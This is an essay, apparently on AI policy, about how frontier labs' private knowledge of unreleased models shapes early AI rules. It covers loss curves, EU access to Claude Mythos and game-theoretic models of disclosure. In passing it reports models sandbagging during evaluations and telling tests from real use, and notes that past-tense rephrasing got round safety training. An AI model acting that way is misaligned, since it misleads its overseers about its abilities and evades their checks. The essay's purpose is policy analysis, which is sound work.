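# How Frontier AI Labs' Private Knowledge Shapes Early AI Rules, and What Regulators Can Do About It

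## What labs know before regulators do, and how AI rules are made

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the limit of current capability. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. For weeks or months before a new model's public release, the lab that built it is often the only party that has tested it. Legislators and officials in the United States and Europe have been drafting the first statutes, codes and standards for such models, and they depend on the labs for much of what they need to know. Economists call this an information asymmetry, meaning that one party to a decision knows relevant facts that the other does not. Regulators of medicines, banks and radio spectrum have faced this problem for decades. In AI, it coincides with early rulemaking, when officials draft the first rules without data of their own.

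The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review written with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations, lists information asymmetries as one of four obstacles to managing AI risk (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026). The others are gaps in scientific understanding, market failures, and slow or badly coordinated institutions. Developers know what data they trained on, what safety problems came up during development and how the model scored in internal tests, but much of this information never leaves the company.

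### One model, from training to release

A lab begins to know more than regulators about a model while training it. Engineers start with a network of billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. They run an enormous amount of text and other data through the network and adjust the parameters until it gets better at a measurable task, typically predicting the next word. The lab measures this work in operations, the individual calculations its chips perform, and the total is the model's training compute. Lawmakers use the same measure to set compute thresholds, which are the numbers of operations, such as 10^26, at which legal requirements apply.

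By the end of a training run, the lab knows exactly how much compute it used, what the dataset contained and how learning progressed. Labs also fit curves to the results of small runs to estimate roughly how well a much larger model will predict text, so a company can have good reason to expect a large improvement before paying for it. But nobody can predict particular skills from these curves, and developers cannot always predict what behaviours will emerge.

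Outsiders have to estimate compute from chip purchases, data centres and whatever the company announces. Nearly all of them can't afford to repeat the run to check, because a state-of-the-art model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Bengio and colleagues estimate that this cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, a rate that would take the largest runs past $1 billion by 2027. Companies also disclose little about their datasets. They have legitimate reasons (intellectual property, competition, security), but secrecy can also hide the use of unlicensed material. This secrecy matters for safety because a developer can keep some dangerous abilities out of a model, such as knowledge about biological threats, by filtering the training data. An auditor who cannot see the data cannot easily tell whether the developer filtered it.

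The lab then trains the raw model further, a step called post-training, so that it follows instructions and refuses certain requests. Staff test the model with standard question sets and long tasks, and they try to provoke it into misbehaving, which is called red-teaming. From these tests the lab learns what the model can do and how it fails. In 2025, after such tests, several companies could not rule out that a new model would meaningfully help a novice develop a biological weapon, and they released their models with extra safeguards. An official drafting a clause on biological risk between the test and the announcement would have known the result only if the company had chosen to share it.

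Internal deployment, the lab's use of the model for its own work, may begin well before release, or without one. Employees who use the model to write code or run experiments learn how it behaves with real tools and permissions, and how much it speeds up their research. Leading companies have internal systems more capable than those the public can use, so this is also where outsiders' knowledge lags the most. Outsiders tend to learn about internal deployment late and from the press. In September 2026 the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, noted that the story broke on the same day as a White House accord under which six companies agreed to police themselves.

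Releasing a model narrows the gap between what the lab knows and what regulators know, because anyone can now question the model. Some failures become apparent only at this point, even to the lab. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers tuned language models to sound warm. The tuned models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. But the lab still holds the records of what its users do, and by the time it releases a model, it is usually well into work on the next one.

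### Three kinds of ignorance

Only part of what a regulator does not know is private information held by a lab. That part includes training compute, internal test scores and the safety problems of an unreleased model. A disclosure rule can require the lab to report these facts because the lab already knows them.

Even the labs do not know some facts about their models. Researchers often cannot trace how a given input led to a given output. Engineers in mature safety-critical industries often have to meet a numerical standard of reliability, but AI developers cannot yet offer a robust assurance of that sort about any specific harmful behaviour. Test results can also be misleading. Rephrasing a harmful request in the past tense has been enough to get round a model's safety training. In experiments, models have also underperformed during evaluations, a pattern called sandbagging, and models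 now distinguish tests from real use more often than they used to. A lab may therefore not know whether its model is safe, and requiring it to report to regulators will not change that.

Labs also don't know some facts they could learn, because nobody has run the test or run it for long enough. Bengio and colleagues do not treat these facts as a separate category, but their account of market failures explains why they accumulate. Much of the harm from a model falls on third parties, and a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing its market to a less cautious rival. A law could make this worse if its duties begin only when a developer *knows* of a dangerous capability, because the easiest way to avoid those duties would be not to run the test. The remedy is to require developers to test and to give outsiders some say over which tests they run.

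A regulator will find it hard to tell these situations apart, because a lab can truthfully say "We have no evidence that the model can do this" whether it searched hard and found nothing, ran a weak test, or ran no test.

### How a rule gets written, and why the draft matters

AI rules take the form of statutes, agency regulations, codes of practice and technical standards, but they go through much the same stages. First, a problem gets onto the agenda when someone in office decides it needs a rule. Many problems compete for a place there. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, cites a tracker with more than 150 federal AI bills from a single two-year Congress. Next, someone drafts the rule, including its definitions, its thresholds and the list of who must comply. Companies, academics and campaigners then comment on the draft in a consultation. After that, a legislature or agency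 adopts the final text. Finally, the regulator issues guidance explaining how it interprets the rule.

Guidance can be influential. Dickinson describes how American agencies increasingly avoid formal rulemaking as procedural requirements grow, and instead govern through guidance and informal enforcement, with less openness and accountability. Some government documents on AI are not public. The White House finalized a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, had still not released it in September.

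A lab's private knowledge can enter at any of these stages, but it probably has the most influence during drafting, when hardly anyone has independent measurements to check the company's account. Later commenters mostly argue about the draft's wording. They may get a threshold of 10^26 operations lowered to 10^25, but will find it much harder to persuade the drafters to measure something other than compute. American administrative law also makes larger changes harder at this point. Courts expect an agency's final rule to be a "logical outgrowth" of its proposed rule, and an agency that wants to depart further from the proposal generally has to open a new round of comment.

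*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) argues from the history of the internet that early technical and governance decisions become too hard to reverse as later ones build on them. It advises lawmakers to provide from the start for changing a threshold's value and, if necessary, replacing the metric itself. Lawmakers already have reason to do so, because models improve from month to month while major legislation takes years. Developers can also now raise a model's performance by letting it compute for longer when it answers, which a threshold based on training compute does not measure.

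Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, also thinks early rules stick, and concludes that legislatures should write very few of them. He argues that lawmakers cannot gather the scattered, fast-changing information a good technology rule needs, and that agencies that lack expertise turn to the industry's experts. The resulting law then locks in early designs and protects incumbents. He would leave AI largely to the general law of fraud, contract and tort (the law of compensation for harm), which judges adapt case by case.

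This is a good argument against writing detailed rules without enough information, but it does little to help regulators get that information. A court can order a company to hand over documents, but normally only after someone has suffered harm and sued. Even then, as Bengio and colleagues point out, AI harms are difficult to trace to particular design choices, especially since companies do not publish full information about how they manage risk. They describe governments as facing an "evidence dilemma," because acting early may entrench measures that do not work and waiting may leave the public exposed.

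### Capture and ordinary advice

Industry influence that shapes regulation to serve the regulated industry at the public's expense is usually called regulatory capture. The idea owes most to the Chicago economist George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), although Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he never used the phrase there. Stigler argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. An industry can use the state's power to coerce to get subsidies, keep out new rivals, hinder substitute products and fix prices. Keeping rivals out is often worth more than a subsidy, which attracts newcomers who then share it. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed any new trunk airline to start up since the board's creation in 1938.

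Stigler also tested the theory with data. In the early 1930s all 48 American states limited the weight of trucks, which were taking freight from the railroads. He found that the limits were looser where farmers owned more trucks, where railroads ran longer hauls and so faced less competition from trucks, and where the roads were better. These three factors accounted for about half the variation in the limits on four-wheel trucks. The finding about roads is weak evidence for the theory, however, because a highway engineer with no ties to the railroads would also have allowed heavier trucks on better roads.

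That sort of ambiguity is what Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, object to. Stigler held that one should deduce what a law was for from what it did. But every regulation redistributes income, so a researcher who goes looking for winners will find some. Carpenter and Moss reserve the word capture for regulation that is "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and toward the industry's, by the industry's own intent and action. Anyone alleging it should do three things:

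- offer a model of the public interest that evidence or argument could defeat;
- show that policy shifted away from that interest and toward the industry's;
- show that the industry meant to bring the shift about, and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

The standard is high, and they accept that it may lead scholars to miss real cases. They think airline regulation under the Civil Aeronautics Board probably comes closest to meeting it in the United States, but even there they find the industry's part hard to prove. They also treat capture as a matter of degree. Under weak capture, special interests reduce the benefit of a regulation, but the public is still better off with it than without it. Under strong capture, the public would be better off scrapping the regulation or replacing it entirely.

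For frontier AI, the first requirement may be the hardest to meet. Carpenter later suggested in ProMarket, an online magazine, that one could define the public interest by the statutes Congress has passed, and call it capture when special interests bend policy away from them. Early rulemaking lacks that standard because the statute is still being drafted. The alternative is to work out which rule would have served the public best given all the facts, some of which are private to the lab.

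Labs also give plenty of useful advice. Suppose a lab warns drafters that a training-compute threshold will miss models that gain ability by computing longer when they answer. Outsiders can check this claim, and the rule improves if the drafters listen, even if the lab also profits. Now suppose the lab knows from internal tests that its next model will fall just under the proposed threshold and outperform everything above it, and it recommends the threshold as a sound proxy for danger so that the model will escape the rule. If the drafters adopt the threshold on that advice, all three requirements for capture could be met. In a case between these two, employees describe in good faith what their company happened to measure, but the picture is partial and the resulting rule favors the company. The public still bears the loss, although this is not capture by Carpenter and Moss's test because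 nobody intended it.

### The rule-makers now at work

California's governor vetoed one frontier AI bill, SB 1047, in September 2024 and signed another, SB 53, a year later. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, covers general-purpose models, and the European Commission's AI Office supervises the companies that make them. A White House order of June 2026 asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess a frontier model before release, as Cameron (2026) reported in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act, a bill for uniform national standards, was introduced in July, as Ripon Advance (2026) reported in *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*. By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee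 but none had reached the House floor, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

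## How far unreleased models run ahead of what the public can see

In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both published measurements of models they had not released. Outsiders can use these figures to roughly estimate part of the gap between what a lab has and what rule-makers can examine. But the companies took the measurements themselves and decided what to publish and when. Further evidence comes from Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that the European Union spent months trying to access.

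### Two loss curves

Both companies reported pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, taken before post-training. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate." The tester gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate" as the next token (a word or piece of a word). The tester repeats this for every token in a sample, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and averages the results:

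L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. Researchers also call this loss log-perplexity. For a loss of L, the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave the right tokens is e^(−L), so a loss of 0.99 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 37%.

OpenAI's record begins at roughly that point. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), published on November 22 by the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, lists the losses of 13 models on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code that the company had kept out of their training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and a model at about 0.76 started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between 0.70 and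 0.68, where a model would assign the right token a probability of about 50%.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to this record in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, which they wrote for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. If the newer pace held, OpenAI would get from 0.76 to the window Pachocki describes in five or six months. At the older pace, it would take about three years, which is closer to the time a legislature takes to pass a major statute.

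This extrapolation is fragile. The record has only 13 models, so few points support the steep line. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the graph's shape is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but thinks it possible, and notes that OpenAI admits its sample of test text is small.

OpenAI's chart includes an internal model, which Cotra and colleagues left out of their fit. Mowshowitz sees a huge leap from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 and a further gap between GPT-6.2 and the internal model. OpenAI had listed GPT-6.2 on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, about four days before it published the chart, according to overfeed.news. An official who began testing the newest public model that week would already have been a model behind. The lag in months is harder to estimate because it depends on the assumed rate of progress.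 A difference of 0.01 in loss represents about three weeks of progress at the 2026 rate and more than five months at the earlier rate.

Anthropic replied on December 4, when its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). The curve included internal models from August, September and November. Anyone who first learned of the August model from this chart did so at least three months late, and learned little beyond its loss.

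### What a rule-maker can learn from the curves

The curves are good evidence that pretraining has sped up and that the labs hold better base models than the ones they sell. They are poor evidence of what those models can do. Pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and the lab's software rewards success. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's article, sets the losses of some older OpenAI models beside their scores on a capability index:

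| Model | Pretraining loss (approx.) | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but their scores are 22 points apart. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of this gap to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four, yet it scores 12 points below o3. Anthropic likewise found that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

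In late 2025, a regulator who had seen only OpenAI's loss record would have wrongly concluded that the company had stalled. Mowshowitz points out that pretraining barely advanced in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, because nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from later training and the shift to reasoning models.

The two curves also can't show which company is ahead, because each lab tests on its own code and only the slopes are comparable. Comparisons within one company need care too. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the chart may not correct for this. Kaplan warns that a developer could shift its number by changing how it arranges training or formats the test, which would matter a good deal if a law or an industry agreement attached consequences to the number.

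The vertical axis also doesn't show what skills a model has. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. An official drafting a clause on cyberattacks could learn from the chart that a stronger model exists, but not whether it can break into a bank's systems or how much computing went into it. Raschka wanted to see the same plot with training operations on the horizontal axis. Anyone enforcing a compute threshold might want that too, given Kaplan's disclosure that most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations.

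### How much of the research AI leads

In September 2026 Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how much of the company's research and development AI performs, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it allocates its computing power. Anthropic estimates that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February.

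This may be the most useful number in the set for early rulemaking, but it is also one of the least certain. Outsiders can question a public model, but they can't watch it run experiments at Anthropic. If the estimate is roughly right, internal deployment went from a side issue to a quarter of the lab's research work in six months, while the people drafting rules had little evidence beyond what the company told them. But the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and what counts as "led" is a matter of judgment, so a different rater or a stricter definition could give a quite different percentage.

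Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, and that engineers were merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024. The company concedes that lines of code almost certainly overstate the gain in productivity. It also tested successive models on the same task, making a small training program run as fast as possible without breaking it. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speedup.

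This last result is easier to trust than the poll or the code counts, because the task stayed the same and a computer can time the answer. But it covers only a narrow part of research, in which someone else has already chosen the goal. The evidence on how well models choose what to do next is weaker. Anthropic picked 129 moments at which one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, and asked its models what they would have done. Another Claude model, which could see how each session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the human's choice 64% of the time, up from 51% for the company's best model of November 2025. Because Anthropic picked only moments when the human had gone wrong, the comparison can show that models are improving but not that they have better judgment than researchers.

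### Who decided when these figures came out

No law required either company to publish any of this. Pachocki wrote that the decision "took some consideration," since competitors would get a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but that the urgency of shared safety measures outweighed this concern. He wants labs to adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and not to cross each limit until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan replied that loss has drawbacks as the basis for such a limit. It doesn't capture gains from reinforcement learning, so a cap would push labs to rely more on that stage, which could be more dangerous.

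Both men may well be right. But in each case the company chose when to release the data, and rule-makers received it together with the company's argument for a particular kind of rule. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) covered Anthropic's research measurements by September 17. Anthropic released its loss curve eleven weeks later, after OpenAI had released one and Mowshowitz had publicly called on Anthropic and Google to follow. Between those two releases, Anthropic blacked out most of what METR considered the most informative evidence in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026).

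Publication of these curves is voluntary and can stop at any time. A legislature that based a clause on them could not be sure of getting next year's data points unless the clause also required them.

### Claude Mythos and the European Union

Charts are a thin substitute for a model, and in 2026 European officials found out how long it could take to get the model itself. Mythos is unusually good at finding weaknesses in computer systems, so Anthropic kept it from the general public and gave it only to selected partners. Officials therefore could not simply open an account and test it. The main dates are these:

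- **March 2026.** Anthropic's staff were already using Mythos Preview. In a poll of 130 employees from its research teams, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with it as with no AI at all. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.
- **April.** Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and released it to a restricted group, which used it to look for security flaws under the name Project Glasswing. The European Commission's talks with the company go back to about this time, since BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l'UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) counted five months of negotiation by September 11.
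- **June.** Approved partners received the successor, Mythos 5. Anthropic promised the EU access at around the same time, according to Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI* (2026).
- **September 10.** A Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, confirmed that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had Mythos 5 and was testing it. Version 5.1 remained closed to the EU.

ENISA received OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra, before it got Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). A US export restriction during the Mythos episode may explain part of the delay, so the delay should not be attributed entirely to Anthropic's reluctance.

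Anthropic had a serious reason to be careful. In Project Glasswing's first weeks, Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand software vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. A person still has to fix each one and get the fix onto the affected machines, and Anthropic reports that patching has replaced discovery as the bottleneck in cyber defence. An attacker with the same model could find and exploit the same flaws before they are patched. Giving defenders the model first gives them time to make repairs. Each additional organisation with access is also another place from which an intruder might steal the model.

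That argument works well against a public release, but less well against giving access to ENISA, the public agency that helps coordinate the defence of networks across the EU. If restricted access is meant to give defenders a head start, ENISA has a good claim to it. Anthropic could reasonably have wanted assurances about how the agency would protect its access. Those take time to work out, but OpenAI's earlier agreement suggests that a company and the agency could settle them. The comparison is imperfect because the two companies' models may not have carried the same risk.

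ENISA tests models for their cybersecurity implications, while the Commission's AI Office supervises the companies under the AI Act. Access for one body does not automatically inform the other, and an agency looking for software flaws will not necessarily run the tests that someone drafting a rule on biological weapons or internal deployment would want. Even specialists can run out of tests, as METR did when it measured how long Mythos Preview could work on a task. Its result was "at least" 16 hours, at the upper end of what it could measure without writing new tasks.

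### The delay set against the pace of releases

The length of the delay depends on the starting point. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) puts it at three months for Mythos 5, from the model's release to selected partners until ENISA got access. Measured from the start of the Commission's negotiations, the delay was five months. About six months passed between the poll of Anthropic's staff on the first Mythos model and the confirmation that the EU was testing the second.

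Three to six months would be a short wait in most regulated industries, but new AI models have recently advanced the frontier about every six weeks. Epoch AI, a research group, keeps a dated list of the models that have done so on its capability index. They include GPT-5.2 Pro on December 11, 2025, GPT-5.3 Codex on February 5, 2026, and GPT-5.4 Pro on March 5. The gaps between them were 56 and 28 days, which average six weeks, as do the eight gaps since the end of March 2025. At that rate, the frontier advances twice during a three-month delay and three or four times during a five-month one.

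Anthropic gave partners Mythos Preview in April and Mythos 5 in June, and by September there was a version 5.1. ENISA began testing Mythos 5 after a three-month delay, by which time it was no longer the latest version.

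## What an informed firm tells a rule-maker, and what it leaves out

Officials who cannot examine an AI model have to decide how far to believe the company that can. Economists have studied this kind of problem formally since the early 1980s. Kartik (2009), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, sorts most of this work into two families. In one, the informed party can withhold information but cannot lie, because the listener can check whatever it is told. In the other, the informed party can say anything. Labs communicate in both ways. An auditor can verify a log of training compute, but not an engineer's assurance that the next model will be no more dangerous than the last.

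A made-up example shows how each works. A lab's next model has a hazard, h, between 0 and 1. The lab knows h, while the regulator knows only that every value is equally likely. The regulator chooses the rule's strictness, s, and wants it to equal h. A rule that is too lax exposes the public and one that is too strict blocks useful products, so the regulator's loss is the square of the gap, (s − h)². The lab agrees that a more hazardous model needs a stricter rule, but it always wants the rule to be a little lighter, at h − b, where b is the lab's bias. If b is 0.1 and the hazard is 0.6, the lab wants a strictness of 0.5.

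### Talk that nobody can check

Cheap talk consists of statements that a speaker can make without expense or penalty and that a listener cannot check. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much a listener can learn from such statements when both sides understand each other's motives.

The lab cannot credibly report an exact number. If the regulator believed whatever number the lab gave, a lab with a hazard of 0.6 would report 0.5. A regulator who knew the bias would add 0.1 back, so the lab would report 0.4, and so on. A vaguer statement can be credible. Suppose the lab says only "low" or "high", where "low" means that the hazard is below c. The regulator's best choice is then the middle of the reported range, which is c/2 for "low" and (1 + c)/2 for "high".

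These words keep their meaning only if a lab with a hazard of exactly c doesn't care which one it uses. If it preferred "low", labs with slightly higher hazards would say "low" too. Losses are symmetric, so the lab is indifferent when the strictness it wants, c − b, lies halfway between the two rules on offer:

c − b = ½ [c/2 + (1 + c)/2] = c/2 + 1/4

Solving for c gives c = 1/2 + 2b. With a bias of 0.1, the cutoff between "low" and "high" is 0.7, and the regulator sets a strictness of 0.35 after a "low" report or 0.85 after a "high" one. A lab with a hazard of 0.75 wants a strictness of 0.65, which is closer to 0.85 than to 0.35, so it reports "high" out of self-interest.

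A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare derives the same result with the bias reversed, for an adviser who always wants more of something. It also explains that the two ranges are unequal because the adviser would use their favourite message too often if it weren't the vaguer one. Here "low" covers 70% of the possible hazards and "high" only 30%, so a regulator learns more from a lab that admits to a problem than from one that offers reassurance.

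More than two messages would be better, but they aren't credible at this bias. The indifference condition has to hold at every boundary, which makes each range 4b shorter than the one below it. With b at 0.1, three ranges would need lengths of 0.73, 0.33 and −0.07, and a length can't be negative. With b at 0.02, five messages would work. As the bias grows, the split moves up, and it reaches 1 when b is 0.25. "Low" then covers every hazard and conveys nothing, so from that point on the regulator can only ignore the lab and set 0.5. Kono and Kandori (2021) found errors in Crawford and Sobel's original proof that such equilibria exist, but supplied a correct one, so the theorem stands.

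Cheap talk makes the rule crude. The regulator sets it at 0.35 seven times in ten and at 0.85 the other three, so a model with a hazard of 0.69 gets a rule suited to 0.35. The rule is not too lax on average, because its mean of 0.5 equals the average hazard. The lab is also worse off. Its expected loss is about 0.041, compared with 0.01 if it could commit to telling the exact truth. A lab with a modest bias therefore has a selfish reason to want someone to verify its claims.

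All of this depends on the regulator knowing b. With frontier AI, even the direction of the bias can be unclear. A lab may want a lighter rule, or a heavier one because its rivals would find it harder to comply, as Stigler's theory suggests. A regulator who underestimates a lab's wish for light rules will write rules that are too lax on average. Consulting several advisers can help, and Lu (2017) finds that the best ones to consult have small and opposite biases.

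### Letting the lab write the rule

If so much detail is lost when the firm advises the regulator, the regulator might do better to let the firm write the rule. In *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, Dessein (2002) compared communication with delegation and found that a decision-maker should delegate to a better-informed agent as long as their conflict of interest is not too large relative to the decision-maker's uncertainty.

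When a hazard is equally likely to lie anywhere in a range of length L and the regulator aims for the middle, the expected squared error is L²/12. In the example, this error is 1/12, or about 0.083, if the regulator ignores the lab, and 0.7 × 0.7²/12 + 0.3 × 0.3²/12, or about 0.031, if it listens. If the lab writes the rule, the rule is always 0.1 too lax, so the squared error is 0.1², or 0.01.

| What the regulator does (b = 0.1) | Strictness of the rule | Expected squared loss |
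|---|---|---|
| Ignores the lab | 0.5 | 0.083 |
| Listens to cheap talk | 0.35 or 0.85 | 0.031 |
| Lets the lab write the rule | h − 0.1 | 0.010 |

Delegation is better here because a small, constant bias does less harm than losing most of what the lab knows. When the bias allows only two messages, the regulator's loss is b² + 1/48 with talk and b² with delegation. Delegation also beats ignoring the lab, which gives a loss of 1/12, at some biases too large for informative talk, up to about 0.289. A gullible regulator would do just as well as one who delegated, because the lab would report h − 0.1 and the regulator would adopt it. But with a bias of 0.4, either approach would give a loss of 0.16, almost twice the loss from ignoring the lab.

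This is the best formal argument for letting industry draft its own rules. Engineers who know where a system fails can write a more precise standard than officials who know about the failures only secondhand. But several of the argument's assumptions look doubtful for frontier AI.

One assumption behind delegation is that the lab's bias is small and known. Suppose the regulator thinks a lab is equally likely to have a bias of 0 or 0.5. If the bias were certain to be 0.25, the average of the two, delegation would have an expected squared error of 0.0625 and still beat ignoring the lab. With the uncertainty, the expected squared error is 0.125, which is worse than ignoring the lab. Squaring gives large errors more weight, so even a small chance of a large bias adds a lot to the expected error.

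The calculation also assumes that a rule that is too lax does no more harm than one that is too strict by the same amount. Suppose instead that laxness does 100 times as much harm. A regulator who knew nothing would then minimise s³/3 + 100(1 − s)³/3 by setting a strictness of 10/11, or about 0.91, for an expected loss of 0.28. The lab's draft, always too lax by 0.1, would produce a loss of 1.00. Letting the lab draft the rule would be better than regulating without its knowledge only if the lab's bias were below about 0.05. The factor of 100 is arbitrary, but anyone who thinks a model might help cause a catastrophe should expect the true factor to be well above one. The case for industry drafting is therefore much stronger for the format of a safety report than for the conditions under which a lab may release a model that could help make a biological weapon.

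The calculation measures a rule only by its strictness, so it leaves out other harms. For example, a lab could write a rule of exactly the right strictness whose paperwork only a very large company could afford, which would harm the public by weakening competition.

The agent in Dessein's model also starts out with its information, whereas a lab decides what to measure. Deimen and Szalay (2017) let the expert choose what to learn and found cases in which communication beats delegation. An expert who will make the decision learns what is best for itself, but one who has to persuade a listener knows that the listener will discount self-serving information, and in these cases it gathers information equally useful to both. A lab that expects to write the rule has less reason to study harms to other people. A lab may also avoid running a test if it would want to hide the result, a problem Pei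 (2015) takes up in *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition*.

Legislatures and agencies almost never delegate completely. They ask for a draft and keep the right to reject it. Dessein found that keeping a veto usually leaves the decision-maker worse off than full delegation, unless the conflict of interest is extreme. A firm that fears a veto has reason to write what will pass instead of what its knowledge supports, so real industry drafting may not achieve the 0.010 in the table.

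Dessein also found cases in which the best choice is to delegate to an intermediary. A standards body with a bias of 0.05, halfway between the regulator's and the lab's, is close enough to the lab to get three credible messages from it instead of two. If the standards body writes the rule, the expected loss is about 0.018, which is higher than if the lab wrote the rule but lower than if the regulator wrote it after talking to the lab directly. With these numbers, using the intermediary may be the most delegation a cautious government could accept.

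### Evidence a lab can withhold but not fake

A lab can back some of its claims with evidence that it is free to withhold but would find hard to fake, such as computer records, test transcripts and access to the model itself. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom both showed in 1981 that, under some conditions, a firm will disclose such evidence even when no law requires it. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, called this situation a persuasion game. His main example was a salesman and a buyer, but he also had regulated firms and their regulators in mind.

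Now suppose, on the same hazard scale, that the lab wants the lightest rule it can get and can prove its hazard if it chooses to. If the regulator treats a silent lab as average and sets strictness at 0.5, every lab with a hazard below 0.5 will produce its evidence to get a lighter rule. The labs that stay silent then have an average hazard of 0.75, so a sensible regulator raises the strictness for silence to 0.75. Labs between 0.5 and 0.75 now gain by disclosing, which raises the average hazard of the silent labs to 0.875. This unravelling continues until only the most hazardous lab has nothing to gain from disclosure. The regulator learns every lab's hazard, and the expected loss falls to zero.

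If this happened in practice, regulators would hardly need disclosure laws, because they could announce that they would assume the worst of any lab that kept quiet. But Milgrom pointed out that the argument rests on a strong assumption. In his model the listener can detect any withholding, which amounts to being able to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." He suggested relaxing this assumption by making the amount of evidence uncertain, and left the idea for others to develop.

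Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, used this kind of uncertainty to explain why company managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without harming the business. Investors can't be sure that a manager has a forecast, so they can't tell whether silence means bad news or no news. This lets managers with bad news conceal it by staying silent.

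The same thing happens to the regulator. Suppose a lab holds evidence of its hazard with probability one half, and otherwise has nothing to show. Labs with evidence disclose if their hazard is below some value c and stay silent if it is above. When a lab is silent, the regulator has to average over two groups:

- Labs without evidence, which make up half of all labs and have an average hazard of 1/2.
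- Labs hiding evidence, which make up (1 − c)/2 of all labs and have an average hazard of (1 + c)/2.

The average hazard of a silent lab is therefore

[½ × ½ + ½(1 − c) × (1 + c)/2] / [½ + ½(1 − c)] = (2 − c²) / (4 − 2c)

A lab with a hazard of exactly c must get the same rule whether it speaks or not, so this average must equal c. That gives c² − 4c + 2 = 0, whose solution between 0 and 1 is c = 2 − √2, or about 0.586.

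Every lab with evidence of a hazard above 0.586 stays silent and gets a rule with a strictness of 0.586. For a lab with a hazard of 0.95, that rule is far too lenient. Labs with no evidence get the same rule, which is stricter than their average hazard of 0.5 would justify. About three in ten silent labs are withholding evidence, and the regulator can't tell which ones.

A lab discloses more when the regulator is more confident that it has evidence, but it still withholds the worst results. If the lab holds evidence with probability p, the cut-off is (1 − √(1 − p))/p, which rises to 0.76 when p is 90% and 0.91 when p is 99%. So even a 1% chance that the lab has no evidence lets it stay silent about the most hazardous 9% of models, which are the ones a safety regulator most wants to hear about.

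In this example, however, most of the regulator's expected loss comes from missing evidence rather than concealment. The loss is about 0.057, and would still be 0.042 if every lab with evidence disclosed it, because half the labs have nothing to disclose. This adds to the case for requiring labs to run tests as well as hand over the results they have.

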